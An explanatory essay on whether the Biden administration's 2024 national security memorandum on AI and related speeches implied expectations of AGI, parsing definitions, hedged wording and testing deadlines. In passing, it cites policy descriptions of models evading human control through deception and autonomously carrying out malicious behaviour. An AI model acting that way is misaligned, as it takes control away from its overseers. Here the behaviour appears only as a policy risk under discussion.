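# AGI expectations in the Biden administration's 2024 national security statements

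## The officials, the documents and the terms

In October and November 2024, the administration of US President Joe Biden set out its view of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in three public statements. Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained it in a speech at National Defense University in Washington, and his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, spoke in San Francisco about the technology's promise and dangers. All three statements bear on whether the US government said in 2024 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was coming soon. AGI is, roughly, an AI system able to do almost any cognitive task a human can do.

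The term "artificial general intelligence" appears nowhere in the public text of the memorandum, and neither Sullivan nor Raimondo used it in their speeches. But an official can describe AGI without naming it. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Sullivan reported that some experts expected AI capabilities to grow exponentially, perhaps well within the decade. In *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, Raimondo said that AI had the potential to replace the human mind. Whether such statements amount to a government forecast of AGI depends on their exact wording and on how AGI is defined.

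### AGI and transformative AI

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a survey about twenty years ago collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The paper also describes a 2023 dispute over a research team's report of "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics mostly accepted the team's account of what the model had done but disputed whether it counted as "sparks" of AGI.

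The expected date of AGI depends heavily on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. It also cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers forecast two related milestones. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. This survey, taken a year before the memorandum, can therefore support a forecast of AGI within a generation or after the end of this century, depending on which milestone a reader counts as AGI.

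Commercial interest makes the term even less clear. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that many definitions come from the companies that build the models, and says that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI. The broad meaning, ability at almost any cognitive task, is probably the most useful for the 2024 texts, because the officials talked about general-purpose systems and human minds and hardly mentioned shares of economic output.

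Transformative AI is defined by its effects. The term covers AI that changes the economy, science or the balance of power on a very large scale, whether or not it counts as AGI. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) recommended the term in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* because an AI system might have enormous effects on society without human-level cognition.

The AI system that predicts how proteins fold changed a whole branch of biology, but nobody would call it AGI, because it could not draft a letter or plan a budget. Sullivan used protein folding as an example in his speech, though to make a point about speed. Up to 2018, he said, scientists had worked out the structures of around 150,000 proteins, sometimes after years of effort on a single one. By 2022 a team at Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions, nearly every protein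 known to science.

How transformative protein prediction was depends on the definition used. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI requires a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and protein prediction falls well short of that. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone separate three claims that people often confuse: that AI will change one important domain irreversibly, as nuclear weapons changed war; that it will spread through the economy, as electricity did; and that it will remake society, as the industrial revolution did. They also complain that speakers rarely make clear which they mean, and they list a 2018 White House statement as one example of loose usage.

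The complaint also applies to the 2024 statements. Sullivan called AI "potentially transformative", and the administration wrote in the memorandum that AI "could transform the national security mission". A reader can't tell from either phrase which of the three claims the writer meant, and neither phrase implies AGI.

### The officials and the memorandum

Sullivan had been national security adviser, the president's chief aide on foreign and defence policy, since January 2021. "APNSA" in the title of his speech stands for the post's formal name, Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs. Raimondo, a former governor of Rhode Island, ran the Commerce Department, which housed the AI Safety Institute (AISI). AISI staff tested advanced AI models with the developers' voluntary cooperation. Ben Buchanan, previously a Georgetown University professor, was the White House special adviser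 for AI.

A National Security Memorandum is a written directive in which the president states a policy and assigns tasks to the heads of departments and agencies, usually with deadlines. Presidents rename the series, and Donald Trump's equivalent from June 2026 is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Biden's AI memorandum, number 25 in his series, is the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It opens with a few pages of policy reasoning. Most of the rest is instructions, such as an order for AISI to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier AI models (general-purpose systems near the cutting edge) within 180 days. The memorandum also has a classified annex, so nobody outside government can be certain that the whole document never mentions AGI. An official told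 reporters that the annex dealt primarily with threats from adversaries.

Biden had called for the memorandum a year earlier in Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, which he signed on October 30, 2023. In section 4.8, he told the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy to run a process across the agencies and send him a proposed memorandum within 270 days, by July 26, 2024. He signed the result about three months after that deadline. He had asked in particular for guidance on adopting AI in national security work, with safeguards where it might affect people's rights or safety, and for continued action against adversaries' use of AI.

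Section 4.8 did not require the drafters to estimate when any AI capability would arrive. Their statements about the future of AI mainly explain why the agencies should act soon.

*The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists federal agencies, American AI companies, allies, and rivals such as China as the memorandum's likely audiences. Officials told CSIS that early strategy papers on nuclear weapons and space had directly inspired the memorandum. CSIS gives the example of NSC-68, the 1950 paper that recommended a massive American arms buildup against the Soviet Union. Given those precedents, the memorandum was partly a signal, and its writers had reasons to sound urgent but not far-fetched that had little to do with their private estimates of AI progress.

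### From the press call to the last interview

The statements came over less than seven weeks, with a presidential election in the middle.

- October 23, 2024: two senior administration officials brief reporters in a background call, on condition that the reporters do not name them. The White House later posts a transcript.
- October 24: the administration releases the memorandum, together with a summary, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), and a companion framework of rules for agencies' use of AI. Sullivan speaks at National Defense University the same day.
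- November 5: Trump wins the presidential election, having campaigned on a platform that promised to revoke Executive Order 14110.
- November 20: Raimondo speaks in San Francisco on the first day of a two-day meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study and test AI.
- December 9: Buchanan gives a public interview at CSIS, with 42 days of the administration left.

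The election changed what the later speakers could promise. Sullivan spoke before it, to officers who would carry out the memorandum, when the next president could still have been Biden's vice president, Kamala Harris. Raimondo and Buchanan spoke after it, for an outgoing government. Whoever won, the memorandum would depend on Biden's successors. Only two of the tasks with deadlines counted from the day of signing fell due before he left office on January 20, 2025, and each was an order to set up a working group.

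In the December interview, transcribed in CSIS's *Fireside Chat* (2024), the interviewer, Gregory Allen, brought up AGI by name and described the memorandum as "wrestling openly" with its possible consequences. Buchanan answered that the memorandum was about a shift from single-task systems to general-purpose ones, and added the words "without getting into the AGI discussion".

### What the leading models could do in autumn 2024

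The best-known AI systems of the time were ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. Each ran on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text that responds to requests in ordinary language. A single model could summarise a report, translate it, answer questions about it and write computer code. Most earlier military and intelligence AI systems did one job each, such as recognising faces or voices. CSIS treats the new models' wider range of abilities as the main reason the memorandum focuses on frontier models.

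The models were also unreliable, and none of the public ones could be trusted to complete a day's skilled work unsupervised. On the October 23 call, a reporter from Defense One, a military news site, raised the models' tendency to "hallucinate", or state falsehoods as fact. The officials did not dispute this, but replied that agencies would have to accredit systems before using them and that the government was still at the stage of pilots and experiments.

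Attempts to rate how general these systems are have placed them low or in the middle of the scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, which put frontier language models on the first rung, "Emerging AGI". Sarma and colleagues report another scale, on which 100% stands for AGI and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 57%. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the models available to officials in October 2024 probably belong somewhere between the two. An official who expected AGI soon was therefore expecting systems much more capable than the products then on sale.

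### Four questions for every statement

Official statements about AI mix predictions, warnings and instructions, often within a paragraph. Four questions help to separate them: what capability the speaker describes, by what date, how probable the speaker says it is, and whose claim it is.

Saying that AI will be "more powerful" is a much weaker claim about capability than saying it will be "able to do an analyst's job", since almost any progress would make the first claim true. A prediction that names a year can turn out wrong, while one that says "the near future" can stand for a long time before anyone has to admit a mistake. The verb usually indicates probability, since "will" commits a speaker to an outcome and "may" or "could" only to its being possible.

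A statement's voice depends on the standing of whoever issued it and on whether the speaker is making the claim or passing on someone else's. A president's signed directive carries more weight than a cabinet member's speech, which carries more than an unnamed official's remark on a call. The exact wording can also be uncertain. The Commerce Department published Raimondo's speech as prepared for delivery, but TIME quoted her as saying that advancing AI "is the right thing to do", which is not in the prepared text.

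Three invented sentences show how the questions work.

| Invented sentence | What capability? | By when? | How probable? | Whose voice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "By 2028, AI will do almost any office job as well as a person." | Almost any office job, at human level | 2028 | Treated as certain | The speaker's own |
| "AI will probably take over much of an intelligence analyst's work in the coming years." | Much of one job | Within some years | More likely than not | The speaker's own |
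| "Some experts believe AI could one day outthink us." | Unclear | No date | Merely possible | Unnamed experts' |

The sentence about office jobs is a firm forecast that anyone can check at the end of 2028. If people still do many office jobs better than machines, the speaker was wrong. The sentence about experts is fully hedged. It would remain true even if machines made no progress for a century, because it requires only that some experts once held the belief. The analyst sentence is harder to judge, and it is the most common kind in government writing. It is fairly firm on probability and voice, looser on the capability and vague on the date, so a critic and a defender could argue for years over whether it had come true.

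A national security adviser who tells an audience of officers that some experts expect explosive progress is hedging, but he is at least telling them that the view deserves their time. But taking a possibility seriously is different from expecting it to happen. Sarma and colleagues observe that defence planners prepare for crises without waiting for agreement on how likely they are. An order to get ready for very powerful AI is therefore weak evidence that whoever gave it thought such AI was likely.

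## What the memorandum meant by frontier AI

The memorandum's main term for advanced AI is "frontier AI model", which section 7(a)(v) defines as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance". Performance is measured by "widely accepted publicly available benchmarks", or by similar assessments of reasoning, science and overall capabilities. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks used to compare models.

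Under the memorandum's definition, a frontier AI system has to handle many kinds of work and score close to the best systems of its day. This standard is relative, so some systems would qualify even if the best ones were weak.

### Which systems qualify

The models behind ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which CSIS gives as examples, easily met the memorandum's definition of frontier AI in October 2024. Each was general-purpose and stood near the top of the public rankings. They were unreliable, but the definition doesn't consider reliability.

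An AGI built later would also meet the memorandum's definition of frontier AI. It would be general-purpose almost by definition, and it would presumably beat every earlier model on the benchmarks. Because the term covers both a product already on sale in 2024 and a machine that nobody had built, the term by itself is not evidence that the drafters expected AGI.

The memorandum's definition of frontier AI ranks general-purpose systems against one another. Google DeepMind's protein-structure system never qualified, because it does only one job. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is not one now, because its successors overtook it. An AGI could lose its place in the same way if much better AGIs came along. If all progress had stopped on the day Biden signed the memorandum, the world would still have frontier models in 2050. Because the definition works equally well under stagnation and explosive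 growth, it contains no forecast of either.

The memorandum ordered the main agencies to report on their work every year for at least five years, and a fixed standard of ability would probably have gone out of date in that time. The term is also not tied to one technology. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, described the memorandum's frontier AI as a class of large models "based on the transformer architecture", the network design behind current language models, but Section 7 contains no such limit. In defining the technical secrets that would let a thief copy a model, the memorandum even acknowledges that "future paradigms" might depend on different secrets.

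The drawback of this flexibility is that the definition sets no level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need different treatment. The Trump administration took the opposite approach in June 2026. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency designates a model as a "covered frontier model" if its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, so any number of models could qualify, including none. But the order doesn't contain a threshold either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined and gives officials 60 days to settle the meaning.

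### From single-purpose tools to general-purpose models

Section 1(d) of the memorandum explained its focus on these systems by saying that recent innovations had brought "a paradigm shift within the AI field", mostly outside government. It described large language models as the clearest example of a trend that also included other "increasingly general-purpose and computationally intensive systems".

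CSIS describes the older paradigm as supervised deep learning, which produced most of the AI that spread after 2012. Engineers train a network on examples that people have labelled, such as photographs marked with the name of the person in them, and the network learns that one task. An agency that also wants to recognise voices must collect labelled recordings and train again. A large language model usually needs no retraining for a new task. According to CSIS, the memorandum mostly leaves out the AI of 2012 to 2022, which Executive Order 14110 had covered.

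The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, published its staff's line-by-line comments on the memorandum as CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2024). Michael Depp observed that the government had funded or guided most of the earlier breakthroughs on the memorandum's list, such as radar and satellite navigation. Vivek Chilukuri wrote "This isn't the Manhattan Project", since private companies were now pushing the frontier, governing themselves and selling mostly to other private companies. None of the CNAS comments on section 1 mentions AGI, though the commentators were specialists looking for the passages that mattered. They took the paradigm shift to be about larger, more general models of the kind already in use.

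Section 1(g) of the memorandum says that, because of "the increasing generality of AI", many functions that agencies had given to "individual bespoke tools" might in future be better handled by systems that rely, at least in part, on "a shared, multi-purpose AI capability". For instance, an agency that had bought separate programs from different contractors for translating intercepted messages, sorting satellite images and summarising reports might do better with one model for all three jobs, perhaps the same model that other agencies used. Section 4.1 tells the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to work out how several agencies could buy and share such systems.

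This is a cautious forecast. The verb is "may", and the forecast would hold even if the new systems depended on the shared model only "in part". Some readers have made it firmer than it is. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) summarised section 1 as a call for changes that included ending the use of bespoke tools, but the memorandum did not order this. The passage describes a general model that might replace other computer programs, and it does not mention replacing people.

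A model can become more general without reaching human-level generality. Suppose an intelligence agency uses a model for three jobs one year and thirty the next, while an analyst checks and corrects everything it produces. The model's range has grown tenfold, but it may still do none of the thirty jobs as well as the analyst. Generality in this sense means how many tasks a system can attempt, whereas AGI requires both that breadth and human-level performance across almost all of it. A trend towards more general systems could end in AGI if it went on long enough and quality kept pace, so section 1 would have suited someone who expected AGI. It would also have suited an official who expected only better office software, since that official could have agreed with every sentence of sections 1(d) and 1(g).

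### Dual-use foundation models

The drafters took over a second term, "dual-use foundation model", from Executive Order 14110, whose definitions they adopted in section 7(a). It comes closer than "frontier AI model" to describing a level of ability. Section 3(k) of that order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets these conditions:

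- The developer trained the model on broad data.
- The model generally learned by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or would after easy modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

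The order gives three examples of such risks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might find and exploit software flaws automatically across many targets. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards to stop users from using the dangerous abilities.

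The criterion about human control sounds the most like AGI, because people who fear losing control of machines usually imagine very powerful ones. But the wording is ambiguous. "Permitting" the evasion of control could describe a model that deceives its own operators, or one that helps a person hide from the authorities. Under either reading, the system need not match humans at most things, since a program can be good at concealment but bad at other tasks, such as planning a budget.

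An AGI would almost certainly meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model, since it could coach a novice through weapons chemistry or search software for flaws. Only a technicality, such as having too few parameters, would exclude it. But the definition sets a level of danger, which a system can reach long before it matches the breadth of human abilities. A model that excelled at one dangerous task and was mediocre at the rest would qualify, even though it would be far from AGI.

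Paul Scharre, commenting on the order in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2023), gave GPT-4 as an example of the general-purpose models that had caught policymakers' attention. He called all three risks "somewhat speculative" but noted early signs of the relevant abilities in the best models.

The order also required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, until the Commerce Department set its own conditions. Scharre reported that officials chose that figure to cover future models but not existing ones. Leaks suggested that GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Scharre put the doubling time of the largest training runs at roughly ten months. At that rate, a fivefold increase would take about 2.3 doublings, or 23 months, so a model released around February 2025 would have crossed the threshold. The administration was therefore writing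 rules for systems a step or two beyond GPT-4. The threshold is good evidence that it expected the scale of training to grow rapidly, but rather poor evidence of what it expected about AGI, because the number of operations used to train a model is only a loose measure of what the model can do.

The memorandum used "frontier AI model" when describing what the AI Safety Institute should test, and "dual-use foundation model" when describing the risks the institute should issue guidance on and the dangers it should warn developers about. The borrowed definition came from Executive Order 14110, which Trump rescinded on January 20, 2025. He left the memorandum in force until June 2026, so for more than sixteen months its definitions section cited a rescinded order.

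### The missing term and the Commission that used it

The memorandum's full public text never mentions AGI. The closest terms are "general-purpose", which appears six times, and "generality", which appears twice. The text also never compares what a machine can do with what a person can do, a comparison central to nearly every definition of AGI. The classified annex could contain a mention of AGI or such a comparison.

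Less than four weeks later, another official body used the term AGI freely. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. The commission's twelve members unanimously submitted its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) on November 19, 2024. The first of their 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. They asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and they wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts a programme's orders ahead of others.

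The commissioners finalized the report's contents on October 11, before the memorandum came out, so they were probably not responding to Biden. They also spoke for a different part of the government, and their recommendation did not bind the president or Congress.

The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains". They added that these systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Set against the memorandum's definition, clause by clause, it looks like this:

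| Element | "Frontier AI model" (memorandum) | "AGI" (Commission) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | General-purpose, with no list of tasks | All cognitive domains and every task |
| Level | Near the best existing systems | At least human, and above the sharpest human minds |
| Yardstick | Public benchmarks or similar assessments | Human ability, with no test named |
| Examples in autumn 2024 | Several products on sale | None |
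| Effect of further progress | The standard rises | The standard stays where it is |

The Commission's definition is much more demanding and not quite consistent, because it combines two standards in one sentence. It describes AGI as "as good as" humans across all domains, but also as surpassing the sharpest minds at everything. A system that equalled a competent professional in every field would meet the first standard but not the second. Many researchers would call that system AGI and keep a stronger word, such as superintelligence, for one that beat the best people at everything.

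The Commission's definition would also be hard to apply. To certify that a machine surpasses the best humans at every task, an official would have to decide what counts as a task and then test the machine on an endless list of them. Under the memorandum's definition, an AISI employee could identify the frontier models in an afternoon by looking at published scores. Unlike the memorandum's definition, though, the Commission's describes what the machine is supposed to be able to do.

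News coverage blurred the difference. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Commission wanted AI capabilities that "surpass anything China has created". That is a relative standard, closer in form to the memorandum's definition than to the Commission's own. The United States could meet it without coming close to AGI.

### Why "frontier" and not "AGI"?

One explanation is that the drafters were avoiding a disputed term. To order agencies to prepare for AGI, they would have had to choose one of its many definitions and face arguments over whether AGI had arrived. They were also writing for foreign governments. Beijing might have read a presidential directive about acquiring AGI as the start of a race, which the Commission was openly proposing. The Commission's report shows that the term was available to the drafters, and Buchanan's later wish to stay out of the AGI discussion fits this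 account.

The word "frontier" also let officials discuss future AI without describing it. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), the fact sheet published with the memorandum, states the "fundamental premise" that "advances at the frontier of AI" would have significant implications for national security. Such advances could range from a slightly better chatbot to a machine more intelligent than its makers.

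The other explanation is that "frontier AI model" accurately described what the agencies had to buy and test. AISI could not have tested an AGI by the spring of 2025, and procurement officers could not have bought one, because none existed. Executive Order 14110 had followed the same practice a year earlier, defining 33 terms but not AGI.

Trump's officials also wrote "frontier" rather than AGI. AGI appears neither in Executive Order 14409 nor in the memorandum that replaced Biden's in June 2026. The new memorandum requires agencies to make "the most advanced frontier models" broadly available to national security staff, but does not define the term. The two administrations disagreed about much of AI policy, yet used the same word in their instructions about the same products. The simpler explanation is that the word suited this purpose, though both may have been avoiding an argument.

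The practical explanation is the stronger one for the definitions and the orders, so the absence of "AGI" from them is weak evidence of what anybody expected. In section 1, however, the drafters were giving reasons, and procurement didn't prevent them from writing that general-purpose systems might one day match people at most intellectual work. They wrote instead, in section 1(e), that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". They chose to leave out the comparison with people, either because they doubted that such systems were coming or because they preferred not to raise the possibility in a presidential directive.

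## How soon the memorandum expected powerful AI

Section 1(e) of the White House memorandum says that "predicting technological change with certainty is impossible", but that the "foundational drivers" of recent AI progress, of which it names four, "show little sign of abating". It concludes that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose", but gives no date or rate of progress.

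### The four drivers

The disclaimer commits the government to nothing. An official who put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 90% could have written it, and so could one who put it at 1%, since neither was certain. The statement about the drivers is much firmer. The drafters make it in the government's own voice, without crediting experts or companies, and people who thought that AI progress was levelling off might well have disputed it. The four drivers are:

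- "compounding algorithmic improvements", or better training methods that build on one another, so that developers get more out of the same computing power
- more efficient hardware
- industry's growing willingness to spend heavily on research and development
- larger sets of training data

Several of these drivers multiply together. Suppose, with invented figures, that in one year chips do 1.5 times as much work per dollar, a developer spends twice as much on them, and better algorithms double what each operation achieves. The developer then has six times the effective computing power of the year before. After three such years, it has 216 times as much as at the start. An official who believed that all the drivers would continue therefore had reason to expect very large increases in the inputs to AI models.

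The memorandum gives no figure for the growth in computation, but Caleb Withers, commenting on section 1(e) for CNAS, thought the trends could probably continue and that by 2030 developers would train models with at least 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4. Such projections depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. At the ten-month doubling time that his colleague Paul Scharre had used a year earlier, the computation used in training runs would grow only about 600-fold between GPT-4's release and the end of 2030, less than a tenth of Withers's figure.

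Since computing power is only a loose measure of ability, the memorandum also needed to claim that more input would keep producing more capable systems. If the drivers underpinned recent progress and are not abating, the natural conclusion is that progress will probably continue, but the memorandum says only that it "may".

The memorandum's wording may reflect doubt that more computing power would keep improving AI, or just a wish to avoid a statement that could later be held against the president. Section 1(e) doesn't show which explanation is right.

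Two other phrases limit the prediction. "Show little sign of abating" describes the evidence available in October 2024 and does not rule out a later slowdown. "Under the current paradigm" restricts the prediction to systems like large language models, so it does not cover an AGI built by a quite different method. The drafters also named no rate of improvement, so even very slow improvement would have been consistent with the prediction.

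The memorandum is much less guarded about the present than about the future. It states in section 1(h) that the "AI frontier is moving quickly", and refers in section 4.2(a) to "the rapid rate of ongoing technological change". Section 6(a) gives the speed of AI's evolution as a reason for the government to learn quickly. None of these passages uses the word "may".

The CNAS commentators read section 1(e) somewhat differently. Scharre called it an important acknowledgement of the trend towards larger and more general models, which is close to what the drafters wrote. Withers went further, crediting them with recognising that it would be reckless not to prepare for dramatic advances, even in areas where current models had disappointed. The section contains no language like "dramatic", but orders later in the memorandum support his claim about preparation.

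### What "could", "may" and "likely" mean in numbers

American intelligence officers have worried about this kind of vocabulary since the early Cold War. Sherman Kent, who helped write the CIA's estimates, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a 1951 estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When the chairman of the Policy Planning Staff asked what odds he had meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

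The intelligence agencies now have an official scale for expressing probability. It is set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. The scale has seven steps, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) through "roughly even chance" (45–55%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Analysts who want to express a probability must use one of the scale's terms, which do not include "may" or "could".

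An older survey does cover those words. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what odds they attached to various expressions. He counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "May" barely met that threshold, and its most common answer was around 50%. The most common answer for "could" was also 50%, but only 60% of analysts came within ten points of it, so he recorded no consensus.

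Four of the memorandum's statements can be set against both measures:

| Wording in the memorandum | What it is about | ODNI scale | Most common answer among Wark's analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "could transform" | AI and the national security mission | Not on the scale | 50%, no consensus |
| "may continue" | AI growing more powerful and general | Not on the scale | 50% |
| "likely to affect" | AI and almost all security domains | 55–80% | 70% |
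| "almost certainly aim" | Foreign states trying to obtain US AI | 95–99% | 90% |

The memorandum uses weaker wording for its larger claims about AI. It says foreign governments almost certainly want American AI, which is the kind of judgement about present intentions that intelligence agencies routinely make. It says AI is likely to "affect" almost every area of national security, but even a small change would count as an effect. Section 1(d) uses only "could" for the largest claim, telling the government to "urgently consider" how AI could transform the whole national security mission. "Urgently" applies to the considering and doesn't indicate how soon the transformation might come.

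A careful forecaster would produce the same pattern, because larger changes are usually less probable than smaller ones. So the pattern does not show that the drafters were hiding a stronger belief, only that they attached no probability to the outcomes that matter most to someone asking about AGI.

In a document of this kind, the "may" in section 1(e) probably doesn't mean even odds, although Wark's analysts mostly read the word that way. The intelligence agencies' 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear programme included a key to its vocabulary, which Treverton (2013) reprints in a CIA case study, *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*. According to the key, "might" and "may" can mark situations in which the analysts are "unable to assess the likelihood", generally because their information is missing or fragmentary. On this reading, section 1(e)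 gives no odds, which fits a paragraph that opens by disclaiming certainty.

These definitions did not bind the memorandum's writers. Directive 203 applies to the intelligence community's analytic products, and the law behind it, as ODNI explains, concerns "finished intelligence products". A presidential memorandum is an instruction from the president, to whom the intelligence agencies ultimately answer. This one was also written to advocate a policy, and the directive forbids analysts to shape their assessments for that purpose.

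The wording suggests that the drafters were not using the scale. At 55–80%, "likely" would leave at least a one-in-five chance that AI would not affect almost all the domains that matter to national security. Hardly anyone who worked on the memorandum can have thought that chance was so high. They were using "likely" as most people do, to mean that they expected something without putting a number on it. "Almost certainly" may be different, because it appears in the section on foreign intelligence threats, where a drafter might well have taken the phrase from an intelligence assessment.

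The directive is still a useful standard of comparison, because many of the memorandum's recipients ran agencies that had to follow it. It tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong, and to address "the likelihood, timing, and nature" of what they forecast. As a forecast of AI, section 1(e) would have met none of these requirements. It gives no likelihood or timing, and it describes the outcome only vaguely, as "more powerful and general-purpose". It does better on the directive's requirement that analysts name indicators that would change their judgement. The four drivers could serve as such indicators, since a fall in investment or a halt in algorithmic progress would have given officials a reason to lower their expectations.

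### The fact sheet and the press call

The administration's texts explaining the memorandum used firmer language. The "fundamental premise" of the White House fact sheet is that progress in frontier AI "will" have "significant implications" "in the near future". Wark's analysts most often took "will" to mean a 100% probability.

"The near future" is vague. Wark tested a slightly more precise phrase, "next few years", and respondents disagreed about its meaning: 19% took it to mean two to three years, 30% two to four, and 34% two to five. Readers of the fact sheet in 2024 probably differed at least as widely about "the near future". Anyone who wanted to show that the premise had failed would have had to wait a long time, and people could still have disagreed about whether the period had ended.

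The memorandum never states its expectations for AI in these terms. Section 3.3 refers three times to "current and near-future AI systems", but there the phrase identifies the systems that agencies should test, and the section says only that such systems "could pose" significant risks. The fact sheet combines the confidence of the memorandum's passages on the present with the time frame of its passages on testing, and so makes a near-term prediction that is not in the document the president signed.

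On the October 23 background call, a senior official said the administration's whole approach to AI rested on the premise that capabilities from the large language model revolution "are poised to shape geopolitical, military, and intelligence competition", according to the White House transcript. "Poised" implies that the effect is close and that little stands in its way, but the official gave no date. An anonymous remark also carries less authority than either written text.

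Frontier AI was already shaping geopolitical competition two years before an official called it "poised" to do so. The administration restricted exports of advanced chip technology to China in October 2022, and CSIS sees the strategic importance of frontier AI as a larger, mostly unstated reason for the restrictions. The military part of the prediction was less certain. Sam Bresnick, a contributor to CSET's *The National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the memorandum named no military applications for state-of-the-art systems, and that the obvious candidates, such as help with decisions and logistics, were still largely unproven.

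The summaries were firmer than the memorandum about probability and somewhat firmer about timing, but no firmer about capability. "Significant implications" could mean that AI would do most of an intelligence agency's work, or that it would help spies write better phishing emails. On the same call, an official said the government wanted experiments to "tease out" which missions suited which systems. That makes sense for a tool of uneven quality, but it would be an odd priority for someone who expected AI to be good at nearly everything within a year or two.

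The difference in tone probably means little. The same White House issued all three texts within about a day, and press officers usually change "may" to "will" when they have one paragraph to explain why a document matters.

### The deadlines and the testing orders

An official's orders can reveal expectations that the official's prose leaves out. Someone who says that it may rain and then cancels a picnic has told you something about the odds. The memorandum's orders on AI testing came with these deadlines, among others:

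| Deadline | Date | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | February 21, 2025 | The National Security Agency develops rapid classified tests of models' offensive cyber abilities |
| 180 days | April 22, 2025 | AISI seeks tests of at least two frontier models before their release |
| 210 days | May 22, 2025 | Agencies draw up a plan for classified tests of chemical and biological threats |
| 270 days | July 21, 2025 | AISI sends the president its first annual report on test results |
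| 540 days | April 17, 2026 | White House offices issue guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer |

The main agencies' own annual reports would run for at least five years after the first, to the middle of 2030.

The order with the 180-day deadline is the most suggestive. AISI was to assess whether models could aid offensive cyber operations, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities. The last two abilities sound much like AGI. Many people who expect AGI soon think AI systems will bring it about by taking over the work of building better ones. The argument is that if the president wanted tests for this by April 2025, his advisers must have thought it was close.

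The argument fails mainly because a test for an ability shows only that somebody thought the ability possible. Airport staff screen every bag for explosives, though they expect to find none in almost all of them, because a check takes little effort and a missed bomb could do great harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a round of tests costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 billion disaster if the model were dangerous. The tests are then worth running if the chance that the model is dangerous is above one in 10,000. An order to run them shows that the drafters put the risk above some such threshold, which may be very low.

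Intelligence analysts work on the same principle. ODNI tells them to examine alternatives particularly when "low probability events could produce high-impact results", and the key to the Iran estimate reserves "we cannot rule out" for remote events with consequences serious enough to mention. Treverton also reports a suggestion from Stephen Hadley, George W. Bush's national security adviser, that analysts plot an event's likelihood on one axis and its importance on the other. An order to test combines the two, so a reader who sees only the order cannot tell how much each contributed.

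The wording of the order is also too narrow for the argument. AISI had to consider models that could automate the development of other models "with such capabilities", meaning the dangerous capabilities already listed. A system that adapted a small existing model to write malicious code, and then used it, would arguably count, even if it could not run a research laboratory or do most other kinds of human work.

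The memorandum's 180-day deadline is weak evidence of when its drafters expected powerful AI. About ten tasks share that deadline, including a study of the market for AI talent and an economic assessment of the American AI industry, and six months is a convenient period for a government assignment. The longest deadline for any single task, 540 days, applies to guidance on computer-based research in biology and chemistry, which the drafters tied to an existing policy on dangerous pathogens.

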